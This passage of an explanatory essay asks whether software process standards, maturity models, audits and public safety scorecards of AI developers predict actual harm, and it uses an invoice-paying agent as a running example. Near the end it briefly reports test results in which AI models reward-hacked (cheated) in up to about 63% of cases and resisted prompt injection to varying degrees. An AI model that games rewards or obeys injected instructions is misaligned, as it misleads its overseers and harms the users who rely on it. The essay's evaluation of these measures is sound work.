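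Response to intervention is whether, and by how much, failures fall when somebody deliberately improves the surrogate. The surrogate in CAST failed this test. For frequent errors, a developer can measure the response by keeping a table like the one for the invoice agent. For rare and severe harms, there may be no failures to count, so the developer has to substitute a more frequent event, such as a payment that a guard blocked. Such a near miss is also a surrogate and needs its own justification, because the mistakes that a guard catches may differ from the ones that get past it.

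Validation covers resistance to gaming, which depends on how easily someone could improve the surrogate without improving the outcome, and on who would gain by doing so. Faking a year of payment records that the owner's clerks have checked is much harder than writing a policy document that nobody follows. Resistance also depends on who holds the measure. If the vendor keeps the test invoices, an honest engineer can spoil the test as thoroughly as a dishonest one by tuning the agent until its score stops rising.

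## What adherence to engineering standards has predicted

Civil aviation relies on process adherence more than most industries do. Airliners have carried software certified on this basis for decades, so aviation is a good place to study whether process adherence predicts safe outcomes.

### How aviation certifies software

Developers of airliner software follow DO-178C, a guidance document that the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Engineers first list the ways the aircraft system containing the software could fail and rate how badly each failure would affect the aircraft and the people on board. The worst failure the software could contribute to determines its assurance level, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

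| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

An independent check is one that somebody other than the author of the work carries out.

Many of the objectives concern tracing. The owner of the invoice agent could ask for the same tracing in the short conventional program that releases payments. Its developer would write down a requirement such as "release no payment larger than the matching order". A reviewer would trace that requirement to the code that compares the two amounts, and then to a test in which the payment is one cent too large. The reviewer would also trace each line of code back to a requirement. The developer would have to justify or remove any line that has none, because it may do something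 nobody asked for.

The regulator's specialists, or engineers the regulator has delegated the job to, then examine samples of the plans, records of reviews, test results and lists of open problems at several stages of a project. They do not measure how often the software fails, and their approval does not include a failure rate.

### Why software gets no failure rate

Certification rules do set a numerical limit for aircraft systems as a whole. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operating life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which leads to the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

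Engineers can work towards this number with hardware. Pumps wear out at rates that a manufacturer can measure by running many of them, and if two pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both is the product of two small probabilities. Software instead fails when an input reaches a mistake that was there from the first day, and every copy contains the same mistake, so carrying two copies gives no protection. Software still has a failure rate, which is how often real use reaches such mistakes, but nobody can measure a rate as low as one in a billion hours. A developer following DO-178C therefore argues that the mistakes are absent.

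IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment in factories and chemical plants, separates the two kinds of failure. Random hardware failures result from physical wear and happen at unpredictable times. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or operation, and recur until somebody corrects the mistake. Designers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a valve that must close on demand, SIL 4 means the hardware's average probability of a dangerous failure is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per demand. Engineers calculate whether the hardware meets this target.

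For the valve's software, the standard uses the same label to grade development techniques as recommended or highly recommended at each level. Using every technique listed for SIL 4 does not show that the software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, but the label is easy to read that way because the standard attaches a numerical failure limit to it for hardware.

### The in-service record

Bloomfield and Rushby think the safety record of commercial aircraft justifies how regulators certify them. Airliners have had digital flight controls since the late 1980s, and defenders of the certification guidelines often point out that investigators have not blamed any fatal airliner accident on software that failed to meet its written requirements.

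There have been close calls. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up sharply near Perth because a hidden software error let it use readings from an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The crew landed safely. In 2008 the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pushed the nose down in response to false sensor readings, which injured more than 100 people. The designers of the computers' algorithm had not foreseen that pattern of readings.

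The worst case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, software pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. The code did what its requirements specified. Boeing's hazard assessment had rated an unintended activation as less than catastrophic, and every later step in the process relied on that rating.

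The record therefore supports the narrow claim that adherence to DO-178C predicts code that matches its requirements. Adherence is much weaker evidence that the requirements are right. Bloomfield and Rushby describe identifying assumptions about a system's surroundings as often the most difficult and error-prone part of the engineering, and this work mostly happens before the software process begins.

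Critics doubt that the record shows what the objectives contribute. John McDermid, a safety researcher at the University of York, argued in the early 2000s that standards assign stricter techniques to higher levels without evidence that those techniques deliver the reliability the levels imply. Rushby has made the related point that the aviation guidelines seem to work, but nobody can say which parts are responsible. In the table of levels, for example, Level A adds two objectives and 12 independent checks to Level B, while the limit for a catastrophic failure is usually a hundred times stricter than the limit for a hazardous one. RTCA doesn't claim that the additions make software a hundred times more reliable, and no existing data could show whether they do.

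Such data would be hard to collect. Every modern airliner goes through much the same process, so there is no comparison group. Airliners also have backup systems, trained pilots and experienced manufacturers who change proven designs slowly, and any of these could account for much of their safety record.

Defenders reply that the objectives overlap on purpose, so that one review can catch a mistake another missed. They add that dropping some objectives would be an experiment on passengers, and that trust in the standard is based on using all of them together. This seems a good reason for aviation to keep all 71 objectives. It gives much less support to an AI developer who adopts ten of them, since the record doesn't cover a set of ten.

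Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Overarching Properties, a proposed basis for future certification of civil aircraft in the United States. The properties are an attempt to state the purpose of the long list. They reduce it to the three steps of conventional assurance, which check the specification, the program and any code that the requirements did not call for.

They also explain how such an argument can be combined with testing. After *n* hours without a failure, an observer with no prior opinion can give only even odds of another *n*, as Littlewood and Strigini calculated. If good engineering has already made the observer 95% confident that the software contains no dangerous faults, *n* failure-free hours make another 10*n* likely. A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would support that year's flying, and that year's experience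 would support the next. Ten copies running in parallel would complete the testing in about six weeks.

In the worst case, where any fault in the software causes failures at the rate that would make the observer's forecast most wrong, the chance of getting through the next 10*n* hours without a failure is still about 96%, against 9% for the observer with no opinion. But 95 of those 96 points come from the belief, held before the test began, that good engineering leaves no dangerous faults in 19 products out of 20. Nobody has measured that proportion for DO-178C.

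### Process maturity and defects

Ordinary commercial software fails often enough for researchers to count the failures and compare process with results. Most of this research uses the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), a scale from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. At level 1 an organisation works ad hoc. At level 2 it uses its processes consistently, at level 3 it has documented standards and mandatory training, and levels 4 and 5 add measurement and continuous improvement.

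Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 software products from one large IT firm. Products that the firm built with more mature processes had higher quality. These processes required extra work, but the firm saved more work by having fewer defects to repair, so the products took less total effort and were delivered faster.

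Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan (1998) studied what appear to be the same 30 products in an earlier conference paper, *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement*. They followed one division that wrote 3.5 million lines of code for a planning system between 1984 and 1996. They measured quality by the defects developers found before customer testing and, separately, by those found during it. They controlled for product size and, depending on the model, for complexity or how ambiguous the requirements were. In these preliminary results, a 1% gain in quality went with a 0.45% shorter schedule and 0.61% less effort. Each further process improvement raised quality by less than the one before.

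Those measures stop when the customer accepts the product, so they leave out failures in use. *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011) includes such failures. It covers 7,545 defects over twenty years at an organisation that rose from level 1 to level 5 while building one inventory system of 7.7 million lines. Of these defects, 1,355 appeared after the customer started using the software. The developer and customer audited each other's severity ratings, and a defect counted as severe if it crashed the program or disabled a function that the business needed.

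Average quality can improve while dangerous defects remain, because routine checks may catch mainly the easy ones. Harter and colleagues recount that after nine years of a programme meant to cut defects tenfold, Hewlett-Packard had reduced its defect density by a factor of six but its critical and serious defects by a factor of only 2.5.

At the organisation studied, the share of defects that were severe fell as maturity rose. For a typical project, one more CMM level went with a drop of about 3 percentage points in the chance that a defect found during development was severe, and about 14 points for defects found in use. The estimated benefit in development depended on the project.

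| Type of project | Severe share of development defects at level 1 | At level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| Complex | 66% | 45% |
| Simple | 61% | 60% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |

Small projects showed little change, and neither did projects with ambiguous requirements.

This is some of the best evidence for process adherence because it follows one organisation as its practices changed instead of comparing different firms. It also comes close to testing response to intervention, one of the four checks on a surrogate. Its weakness is that the tools, the staff and everyone's knowledge of the system changed over the same twenty years in which maturity rose. Team experience and turnover made no significant difference in the data. The organisation's drop from level 3 back to level 2 in the thirteenth year helps a little to separate maturity from the passage of time, but a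 single drop in one firm is weak evidence.

Agrawal and Chari analysed 37 level 5 projects from four organisations and found that high maturity reduced the influence of most factors that researchers had linked to effort, quality and schedule. Because the sample included no projects at lower levels, the study cannot establish how much better level 5 is than level 2.

### Security practices in open-source software

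In open-source software, anyone can see both the developers' practices and the faults that outsiders report. The Open Source Security Foundation's automated tool, Scorecard, examines a project's public repository and scores it from 0 to 10 on each of 18 practices, such as having a second person review each change. It also computes a weighted average of the scores.

Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, compared these scores with the number of publicly reported vulnerabilities (security faults) in 2,422 packages. The packages came from npm and PyPI, the main public libraries of reusable JavaScript and Python code. The researchers expected packages with better scores to have fewer vulnerabilities.

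Packages with higher average scores had more vulnerabilities, not fewer. Each extra point was associated with half a vulnerability more, in a sample where the typical package had about two. The relationship was statistically significant but explained only 4% of the variation. Models that used the practices as separate predictors explained slightly more, at most 12%. The most useful predictors included whether developers actively maintained the package, reviewed code, restricted changes to the main version, and published a security policy. Zahan and colleagues recommend these practices as ways to reduce vulnerabilities, but their results do not support that, because a practice can help predict the number of vulnerabilities without lowering it.

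Several features of the data would hide a real benefit. Every package in the sample had at least one reported vulnerability, so the data would not show the benefit of a practice that prevented vulnerabilities entirely. Scorecard measured the previous 90 days of activity, whereas the vulnerabilities could be years old. The tool also gave full marks on some checks to projects that did not use the feature being checked, and 99% of packages failed one check because their maintainers had not enrolled in a self-certification scheme. Some signs of good practice are also easy to fake. Zahan and colleagues mention an attack in which criminals altered the recorded history of a malicious project to make it seem that respected developers had worked on it.

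*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (2025), a later study of npm, used 12 of the Scorecard checks and added two outcomes, the time taken to fix vulnerabilities and the time taken to update dependencies. Code review and active maintenance were again among the practices with strong associations, but whether an association was favourable depended on the outcome. 85% of the packages had no data on the time to fix vulnerabilities.

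### Confounding by scrutiny and size

The most likely reason for the backwards result is that people look harder at some packages than at others. The packages in the first study had an average of 72 million downloads, and 427 other packages relied directly on each. Popular projects attract both careful maintainers and security researchers. Nobody can count the faults in a program, only the ones that somebody has found:

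reported faults = faults present × share that somebody finds

Suppose a careful vendor ships an invoice agent with 20 faults, and a careless vendor ships one with 60. The careful vendor's many customers and paid testers find half of its faults, so its public list shows 10. Hardly anybody looks for faults in the careless vendor's product, so its list shows 3. A buyer who picks the product with the shorter list gets three times as many faults.

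Public databases can omit most of a system's vulnerabilities. Zahan and colleagues cite research in which 62% of the vulnerabilities in the MySQL database server appeared in ordinary bug reports but not in the common vulnerability databases. In another case, researchers applied five detection techniques to a medical records system and found 1,047 vulnerabilities, while the public record listed 11.

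Size also confounds the comparison. Larger programs contain more faults and come from larger organisations, which are more likely to have written procedures. Projects with more developers also tend to have more vulnerabilities. Comparisons that ignore size will therefore make good process look harmful. Differences in funding can instead make process look more helpful than it is, as with the well-funded vendors that had incident plans.

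Controlling statistically for size is fairly easy because anyone can count lines of code, but scrutiny is harder to measure. Zahan and colleagues had download figures but did not adjust for popularity, and they say they cannot explain the result without that adjustment.

One remedy is to have the same testers spend the same number of hours on each product. Another is to estimate the share of faults that testers find. The owner of the invoice agent could plant 20 faults in a copy of the payment software before testing. If the testers find 12 of the planted faults and 30 real ones, they are catching about 60%, which suggests that the software had around 50 real faults. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, in which case the true number is higher.

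### The FDA's precertification pilot

Between 2017 and 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explored whether it could judge medical software partly by judging its maker. Congress wrote the current framework in 1976 for devices that change much more slowly than software. The FDA considered appraising a company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence", giving its products a shorter review, and then monitoring how they performed in use. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quoted one observer who thought the agency wanted to understand quality beyond what product testing can show.

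*The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reports the results of the FDA's pilot. The pilot enrolled nine companies because federal law requires special approval before an agency asks ten or more the same questions. In one kind of test, FDA staff re-examined products the agency had already reviewed to see whether an appraisal of the company could have replaced some of the documents. In the other, they took new products through the normal review and compared the outcome with a mock application built on the new approach.

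The FDA had deliberately not set criteria for the appraisals in advance, and the results were not specific enough to inform regulatory decisions. Reviewers could work with a bare statement that a company was precertified or with a full report, but a summary in between raised more questions than it answered. The companies tracked quality in many different ways, and the agency collected 250 indicators and metrics, which it sorted into nine categories such as complaints, defects and security. It did find that following these indicators over time was more informative than reading a company's procedures alone.

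The FDA found that, for moderate-risk devices as a class, appraising the company could not replace reviewing each device's clinical performance and cybersecurity. Even among low-risk devices, it could not yet identify those for which an appraisal alone would be enough. It thought a good appraisal could still shorten reviews by covering matters common to all of a company's products. The agency also concluded that the scheme was not practical under existing law. It could not require companies to supply the extra information, and any special rules for a participant's device would also have applied to similar devices from companies outside the pilot.

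The FDA's pilot provides little evidence on whether better-run companies make safer software. The FDA listed this link as a premise, and it compared the mock applications with its usual review without following what happened to patients. With nine volunteer companies and few devices, the pilot could not have detected a difference in harm even if it had tracked outcomes.

### What carries over to a learned model

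A learned model has no lines of code that correspond to requirements. Its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights adjusted in training, and no reviewer can point to the weights that implement "never pay the same invoice twice". Reviewers also can't search backward for unwanted functions, because they can't identify and remove the weights that serve no requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that systems with learned components may not qualify for the shortcut that turns 10,000 hours of testing into confidence about 100,000. That shortcut requires a well-founded belief that the system has no dangerous faults. Nobody believes that an AI agent will never make a wrong payment, so its owner has to count how often it does.

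The distinction that IEC 61508 draws is also less clear for learned models. Many AI models choose their output partly at random, so the invoice agent may pay the same invoice correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Such errors look like random hardware failures, but a second copy of the model is a poor check on the first, because both copies acquired the same tendency to misread that invoice in training. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) notes a growing recognition that systems of this kind cannot fit the binary terms of classical safety engineering, in which a component either meets its specification or doesn't.

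Process maturity did little to reduce development defects when requirements were ambiguous. Much of what people want from a learned model is also ambiguous, which is often why they chose one, so process maturity might do little there too. But in the same data, the benefit of maturity for defects found in use did not depend significantly on how clear the requirements were, so it might still help with those.

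Other parts of the standards do not depend on reading the code. Hazard assessment carries over completely, because it concerns what the system can do to people, not how it works inside. The owner of the invoice agent can ask what would happen if the agent paid every invoice twice over a weekend, then decide how strict the rest of the process should be. The 737 MAX shows how important it is to get the hazard rating right. Ordinary software around the model, such as the program that releases the money, can go through the full process with every line traced. Independent review also carries over, though the reviewers examine data and test results instead of code.

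Configuration management, the practice of recording exactly which version of everything is in use, matters more for AI than for conventional software. The record has to include the model's version, instructions, settings and training data. If any of these changes, earlier evidence may no longer apply. A company that rents its model from a vendor often cannot keep this record, because the vendor may update the model without notice. The owner of the invoice agent could require notice in the contract and repeat the tests after each change.

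Developers can still trace requirements in a trained model, but less fully than in conventional code. They can link the requirement "handle credit notes correctly" to the training examples that contain credit notes and to the tests that use them. This shows that somebody thought about credit notes and tried to teach the model to handle them, but it doesn't identify the part of the model that does so, as a link to the instructions would in conventional code. Specialised standards, such as ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles, are beginning to appear but are too new to have a service record.

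Buyers also shouldn't expect one maturity scale to suit every AI project. Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence, and argue that a single scale hides important differences. They propose eight separate dimensions, including the AI's authority, how its environment contains it and how people oversee it, and they don't treat a higher level as better in itself. Their main hypothesis, which they leave for others to test, is that trust depends on matching the AI's authority to the strength of the other safeguards. If they are right, an invoice agent that only drafts payments would need weaker safeguards than one that sends them.

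Problem reporting may be the most useful practice to copy. People can debate aviation's safety record because investigators examine failures and publish the causes. The vendor of the invoice agent could log every wrong payment with its cause and the model version involved, while clerks checked a fixed random sample of payments every month to keep scrutiny constant. After a year or two, the vendor could use this record of outcomes to find out which of its other practices had reduced wrong payments.

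## Audits of AI developers' safety practices

Few buyers have records linking a vendor's practices to wrong payments, and most cannot inspect those practices themselves, but an auditor can inspect them on the buyers' behalf. In an audit of practice, outsiders interview the developer's staff, read its documents, and score what they find against a written standard. That score is a surrogate measure and needs the same validation as any other.

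### Rating a single system

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) describe an instrument that an outside team can apply to many kinds of AI system. They call this assurance because the team examines both how the system was built and what it does, at several points in the system's life, and recommends improvements.

The team first works out who should have done what. It uses a responsibility matrix that lists six groups (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities) against the stages of the system's life, from the decision to build it through to monitoring. Each cell records a group's level of involvement at one stage. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank because these levels differ between systems. For the invoice agent, the vendor's engineers would have the largest role in building the model, the owner's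 clerks would have a large role in testing, and suppliers should have some say in monitoring, since a missed payment hurts them.

The team uses the completed matrix to decide which stages to ask each person about. In interviews lasting an hour or two, it asks what someone in that person's role should consider at a given stage and which tools or processes the person used. It also collects the data, source code, models and documentation.

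The team then uses a maturity matrix to rate 41 topics, such as data collection, monitoring and harm prevention. Each topic gets one rating for process and one for what the process produced, 82 ratings in total. The levels are Lagging (1), Basic (2), Intermediate (3) and Industry-Leading (4). Kim and colleagues call the second kind of rating "outcomes", but they mostly mean things like a working monitoring system, and few of the 82 ratings describe harm.

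Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent has planned to monitor the agent's data and payments, how clerks use it and how it affects suppliers. That plan earns Intermediate (3) for process, and regular interviews with clerks and suppliers would raise it to Industry-Leading. But nobody at the vendor is responsible for deciding when to update the model. The matrix gives this gap as an example of Basic, so the vendor gets a 2 for what it set up.

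The worst rating in a stage decides the rating of the whole stage:

| Worst finding in the stage | Rating of the stage |
|---|---|
| The team could not get the access it needed to rate a topic | 1: inadequate access |
| Lagging | 2: below baseline expectations |
| Basic | 3: meets the baseline, best practice not shown |
| Intermediate or better | 4: meets best practice |

The worst stage in turn decides the system's rating, so the invoice agent can get no more than a 3, however well the vendor did everything else. A vendor with 81 ratings of Industry-Leading and one of Lagging would average 3.96 out of 4 but receive an overall rating of 2.

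This rule stops a vendor from making up for a missing shutdown procedure with excellent paperwork. It also removes the reward for withholding documents, because the whole system gets a 1 if the team lacks the access to rate even one topic. But the result is coarse. A vendor with one Lagging topic gets the same 2 as a vendor with forty, and an undocumented meeting can count as much as an agent that nobody can switch off. A buyer would learn more from the 82 separate ratings.

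The researchers tried the method on a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already retired, and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. The firm's managers had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite scant evidence that the tool was feasible. The team had not adequately consulted its intended users. One user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people further down the line but had no way to find out.

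These are real problems that early questions might have caught, but they are easier to find in a project that has already failed. The researchers also designed the maturity matrix partly from what they learned in the first pilot. They collected no data, performance records or documentation in either case, so they tested only the interview half of the method. The six practitioners they consulted mostly expected the method to work, but one, a lawyer at a car company, could not imagine any organisation he or she had worked with submitting to it.

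### Checklists that shape the test plan

*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a briefing from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, proposes checklists for test leaders in the US Department of Defense. The test leader completes them with the programme manager and technical experts before writing the test strategy. The requirements checklist has 14 items, including whether end users helped to write the requirements, whether the requirements define what the system does outside the model's safe operating range, and whether they specify how users report errors.

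Each answer changes what the testers do next. If the developer has defined the hardware's limits, the testers test up to those limits. If not, they test until the hardware fails. If the developer has a procedure for replacing the model, an AI specialist reviews the documents. Otherwise, the testers ask to watch somebody retrain the model and put it back into service.

The owner of the invoice agent could work the same way. If the vendor has written down what the agent does with an invoice in an unfamiliar language, the owner checks that the agent does it. Otherwise, the owner sends the agent invoices in ten languages and sees how it handles them.

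A checklist used to direct testing carries less weight than a maturity rating, because the tests produce their own evidence. A wrong answer can still do damage, because an unverified "yes" steers testers away from the area they most need to examine. Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to validate the recommendations in pilots.

Scores of this kind are also easy to misread. In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025), researchers mainly from Sandia National Laboratories rate AI systems from 1 to 4 on five dimensions. A high rating for "performance characterization" means that people know how well the system performs, though it may perform badly. An invoice agent could reach the top level on this dimension if its vendor had carefully shown that it gets 1 payment in 50 wrong.

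### Auditing the company as well as the model

The instruments described so far apply to one system at a time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Auditors would verify each company's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Brundage, once OpenAI's policy chief, now runs AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes such audits.

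Public documents are not enough to audit an AI developer's safety practices, since many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. Auditors would examine the model's internals, the training process, how the company allocates its computing power, and the records of its decisions, and they would interview its staff. A company could protect its secrets by showing some material only on its own premises, to a few auditors bound by a strict confidentiality agreement.

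Because auditors will not always get that much access, Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state how much confidence it supports, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 is the peak of current practice. Outsiders do some testing with limited access and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all developers of frontier models.
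- At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Level 3 takes still less for granted. It is not yet feasible.
- At level 4, auditors could rule out deception by the company on anything that matters. That is not feasible yet either, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the proposal describes it as "treaty-grade".

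The argument for auditing the company is that a model can pass every test while the company around it remains dangerous. A thief might copy the model, or an executive might overrule the safety team. Staff may also give an unreleased model wide powers inside the company, where it can do harm. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge the whole from an isolated part. In the invoice example, an auditor who tested only the agent would miss that any of the vendor's engineers can change its instructions without review.

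Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, as the model, the software around it or its users change. They want every finding to include the assumptions behind it and to expire when one of them stops being true.

This audit scheme is a proposal, and nobody has carried it out at the higher levels. Some of its backers would gain from demand for audits. One of AVERI's funders, the AI Underwriting Company, employs two of the paper's contributors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a trade body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is less enthusiastic and holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but do not replace them.

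### Public scorecards

Outsiders without special access can still score companies on what they publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0.

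| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

The experts examined each company's promises but graded it against absolute standards. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. It also judged that stated commitments were an unreliable proxy for practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI because of the gap between their public messages and their conduct. Axios concluded more broadly in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)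 that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

The index partly measures openness. The institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice and cannot verify what companies report. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answers the institute's survey. xAI did not answer this time, though it always had before.

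The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only what companies disclose. Its average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, according to *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Some of the fall in the average came from changes to the index, which added new indicators in 2025 and graded several companies, including xAI, for the first time. But the researchers also find that companies disclose less about training data, computing power and the effects of their models.

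### Process evidence in law and agreements

Legislators have begun to rely on the same kind of evidence. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must run a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, providers may carry out this assessment themselves, although Fortune (2026) described it as external and noted that some people read the Act and its code of practice as implying a need for independent auditors.

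These duties have not started yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Paying suppliers is not on the high-risk list, so the duties would not apply to the invoice agent even after they start.

The Future of Life Institute lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the US state laws that are in force or due to take effect. It gave its experts the relevant provisions as a reference point for grading. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publicly justify any material change. This makes a company's own commitments enforceable, although the company still decides how demanding they are.

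Two California bills from 2025 went further by addressing auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill is among the state laws the institute listed in July 2026.

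The newest commitment at the federal level is a voluntary White House accord that no court can enforce. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The external auditor's usefulness will depend on access. An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show would be working at about level 1 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose.

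### Whether scores predict incidents

All these schemes assume that better practice leads to less harm. Kim and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and call it a widely accepted premise. They do not try to establish a causal link between process and results, and think that doing so would take long studies across several fields.

The AI Safety Index cannot easily show whether companies with better grades have fewer safety incidents, because one of its indicators covers such incidents and how companies respond to them. Having more incidents therefore tends to lower a company's grade. A fair test would have to exclude that indicator and use only grades given before the incidents.

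The index grades can be compared, on a small scale, with newer test results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up that tests how models behave as agents. On reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, two Anthropic models in 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. These results fit the grades the companies had received months earlier. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases, more than xAI's model, although Google DeepMind ranks third on the index. The order was different again on prompt injection, where Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. The grades are therefore informative about some behaviours of some models. Gray Swan's results are also test scores, which themselves have to be validated against real harm.

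There are too few leading AI developers to test reliably whether safety grades predict incidents. With nine companies, the correlation between grades and incidents would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, researchers would need about 30 companies for a good chance of detecting it. Serious incidents are also rare. Suppose that developers with poor grades have one every two years and developers with good grades have one every four. Telling the two groups apart reliably would take about 90 company-years of operation in each group. Nine companies would need two decades to accumulate that, and by then they would be building different kinds of systems.

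The outcome data are also poor. Companies report many of their own incidents, so those that look harder for problems can appear less safe, as closer scrutiny made good open-source projects look bad.

Developers can also change their safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models grow more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute has asked Anthropic to reverse the change.

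There is a reasonable case for revising such a policy, since a rule that only one company follows may do little good, but revision can seriously distort measures of compliance. A developer that keeps eight of its ten commitments has a compliance score of 80%. If it deletes the two it broke, its score rises to 100% even though its conduct hasn't changed. Anyone who scores companies on their promises therefore has to keep using the original list, and should record each deletion as a separate result.

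The prospects for testing whether audits work are much better with ordinary products, because there are many more vendors and errors are frequent. Researchers could recruit 200 vendors of tools like the invoice agent, choose 100 at random for an audit now, and audit the rest a year later. Before the second round of audits, clerks who do not know which vendors have been audited would check 2,000 randomly chosen payments from each vendor. Suppose, for illustration, that the average vendor gets 10 of the 2,000 wrong and that the standard deviation across vendors is also 10. If audits halved the errors, the trial would almost certainly detect the effect. If audits cut errors by a fifth, the trial would probably miss it, and researchers would need about 1,000 vendors to detect it. Checking the payments for 200 vendors would take 20,000 hours at three minutes each. That is expensive for a research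 project, but modest compared with the cost of making a whole industry pay for audits that may not work.

The same trial could show which of the 82 ratings matter. Researchers would learn little from it about rare disasters at the largest developers, and would have to rely on near misses and tests by outsiders to study those.

### Requiring audits before anyone has validated them

People who favour compulsory audits now can point out that much of an auditor's work does not depend on showing that safety practices predict harm. If a vendor claims that it can return to the previous version of its agent within an hour, an auditor can ask to see it done. This tests the claim, whether or not a fast return predicts fewer wrong payments. Brundage and colleagues note that companies in other industries have a mixed record of checking their own work, and a false claim about a safeguard is worth exposing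 even if nobody knows how much harm the safeguard prevents. Audits would also produce the records needed to study whether safety practices predict harm, so waiting for proof before collecting those records could mean waiting indefinitely.

The main objection to these audits is that passing one can reduce safety by giving false reassurance. Managers at Texas City relied on a safety statistic that had little to do with the risk of explosions, and a buyer who sees a certificate may drop its own effective checks. Kim and colleagues worry that organisations will carry out assurance only for show, and Brundage and colleagues fear a "checkbox exercise". The danger grows when the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose rules to stop developers from seeking out lenient auditors, and a body that can disqualify bad ones. Audits also take time from people who would otherwise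 be fixing faults, and a fixed checklist can keep a young field following practices that turn out not to matter.

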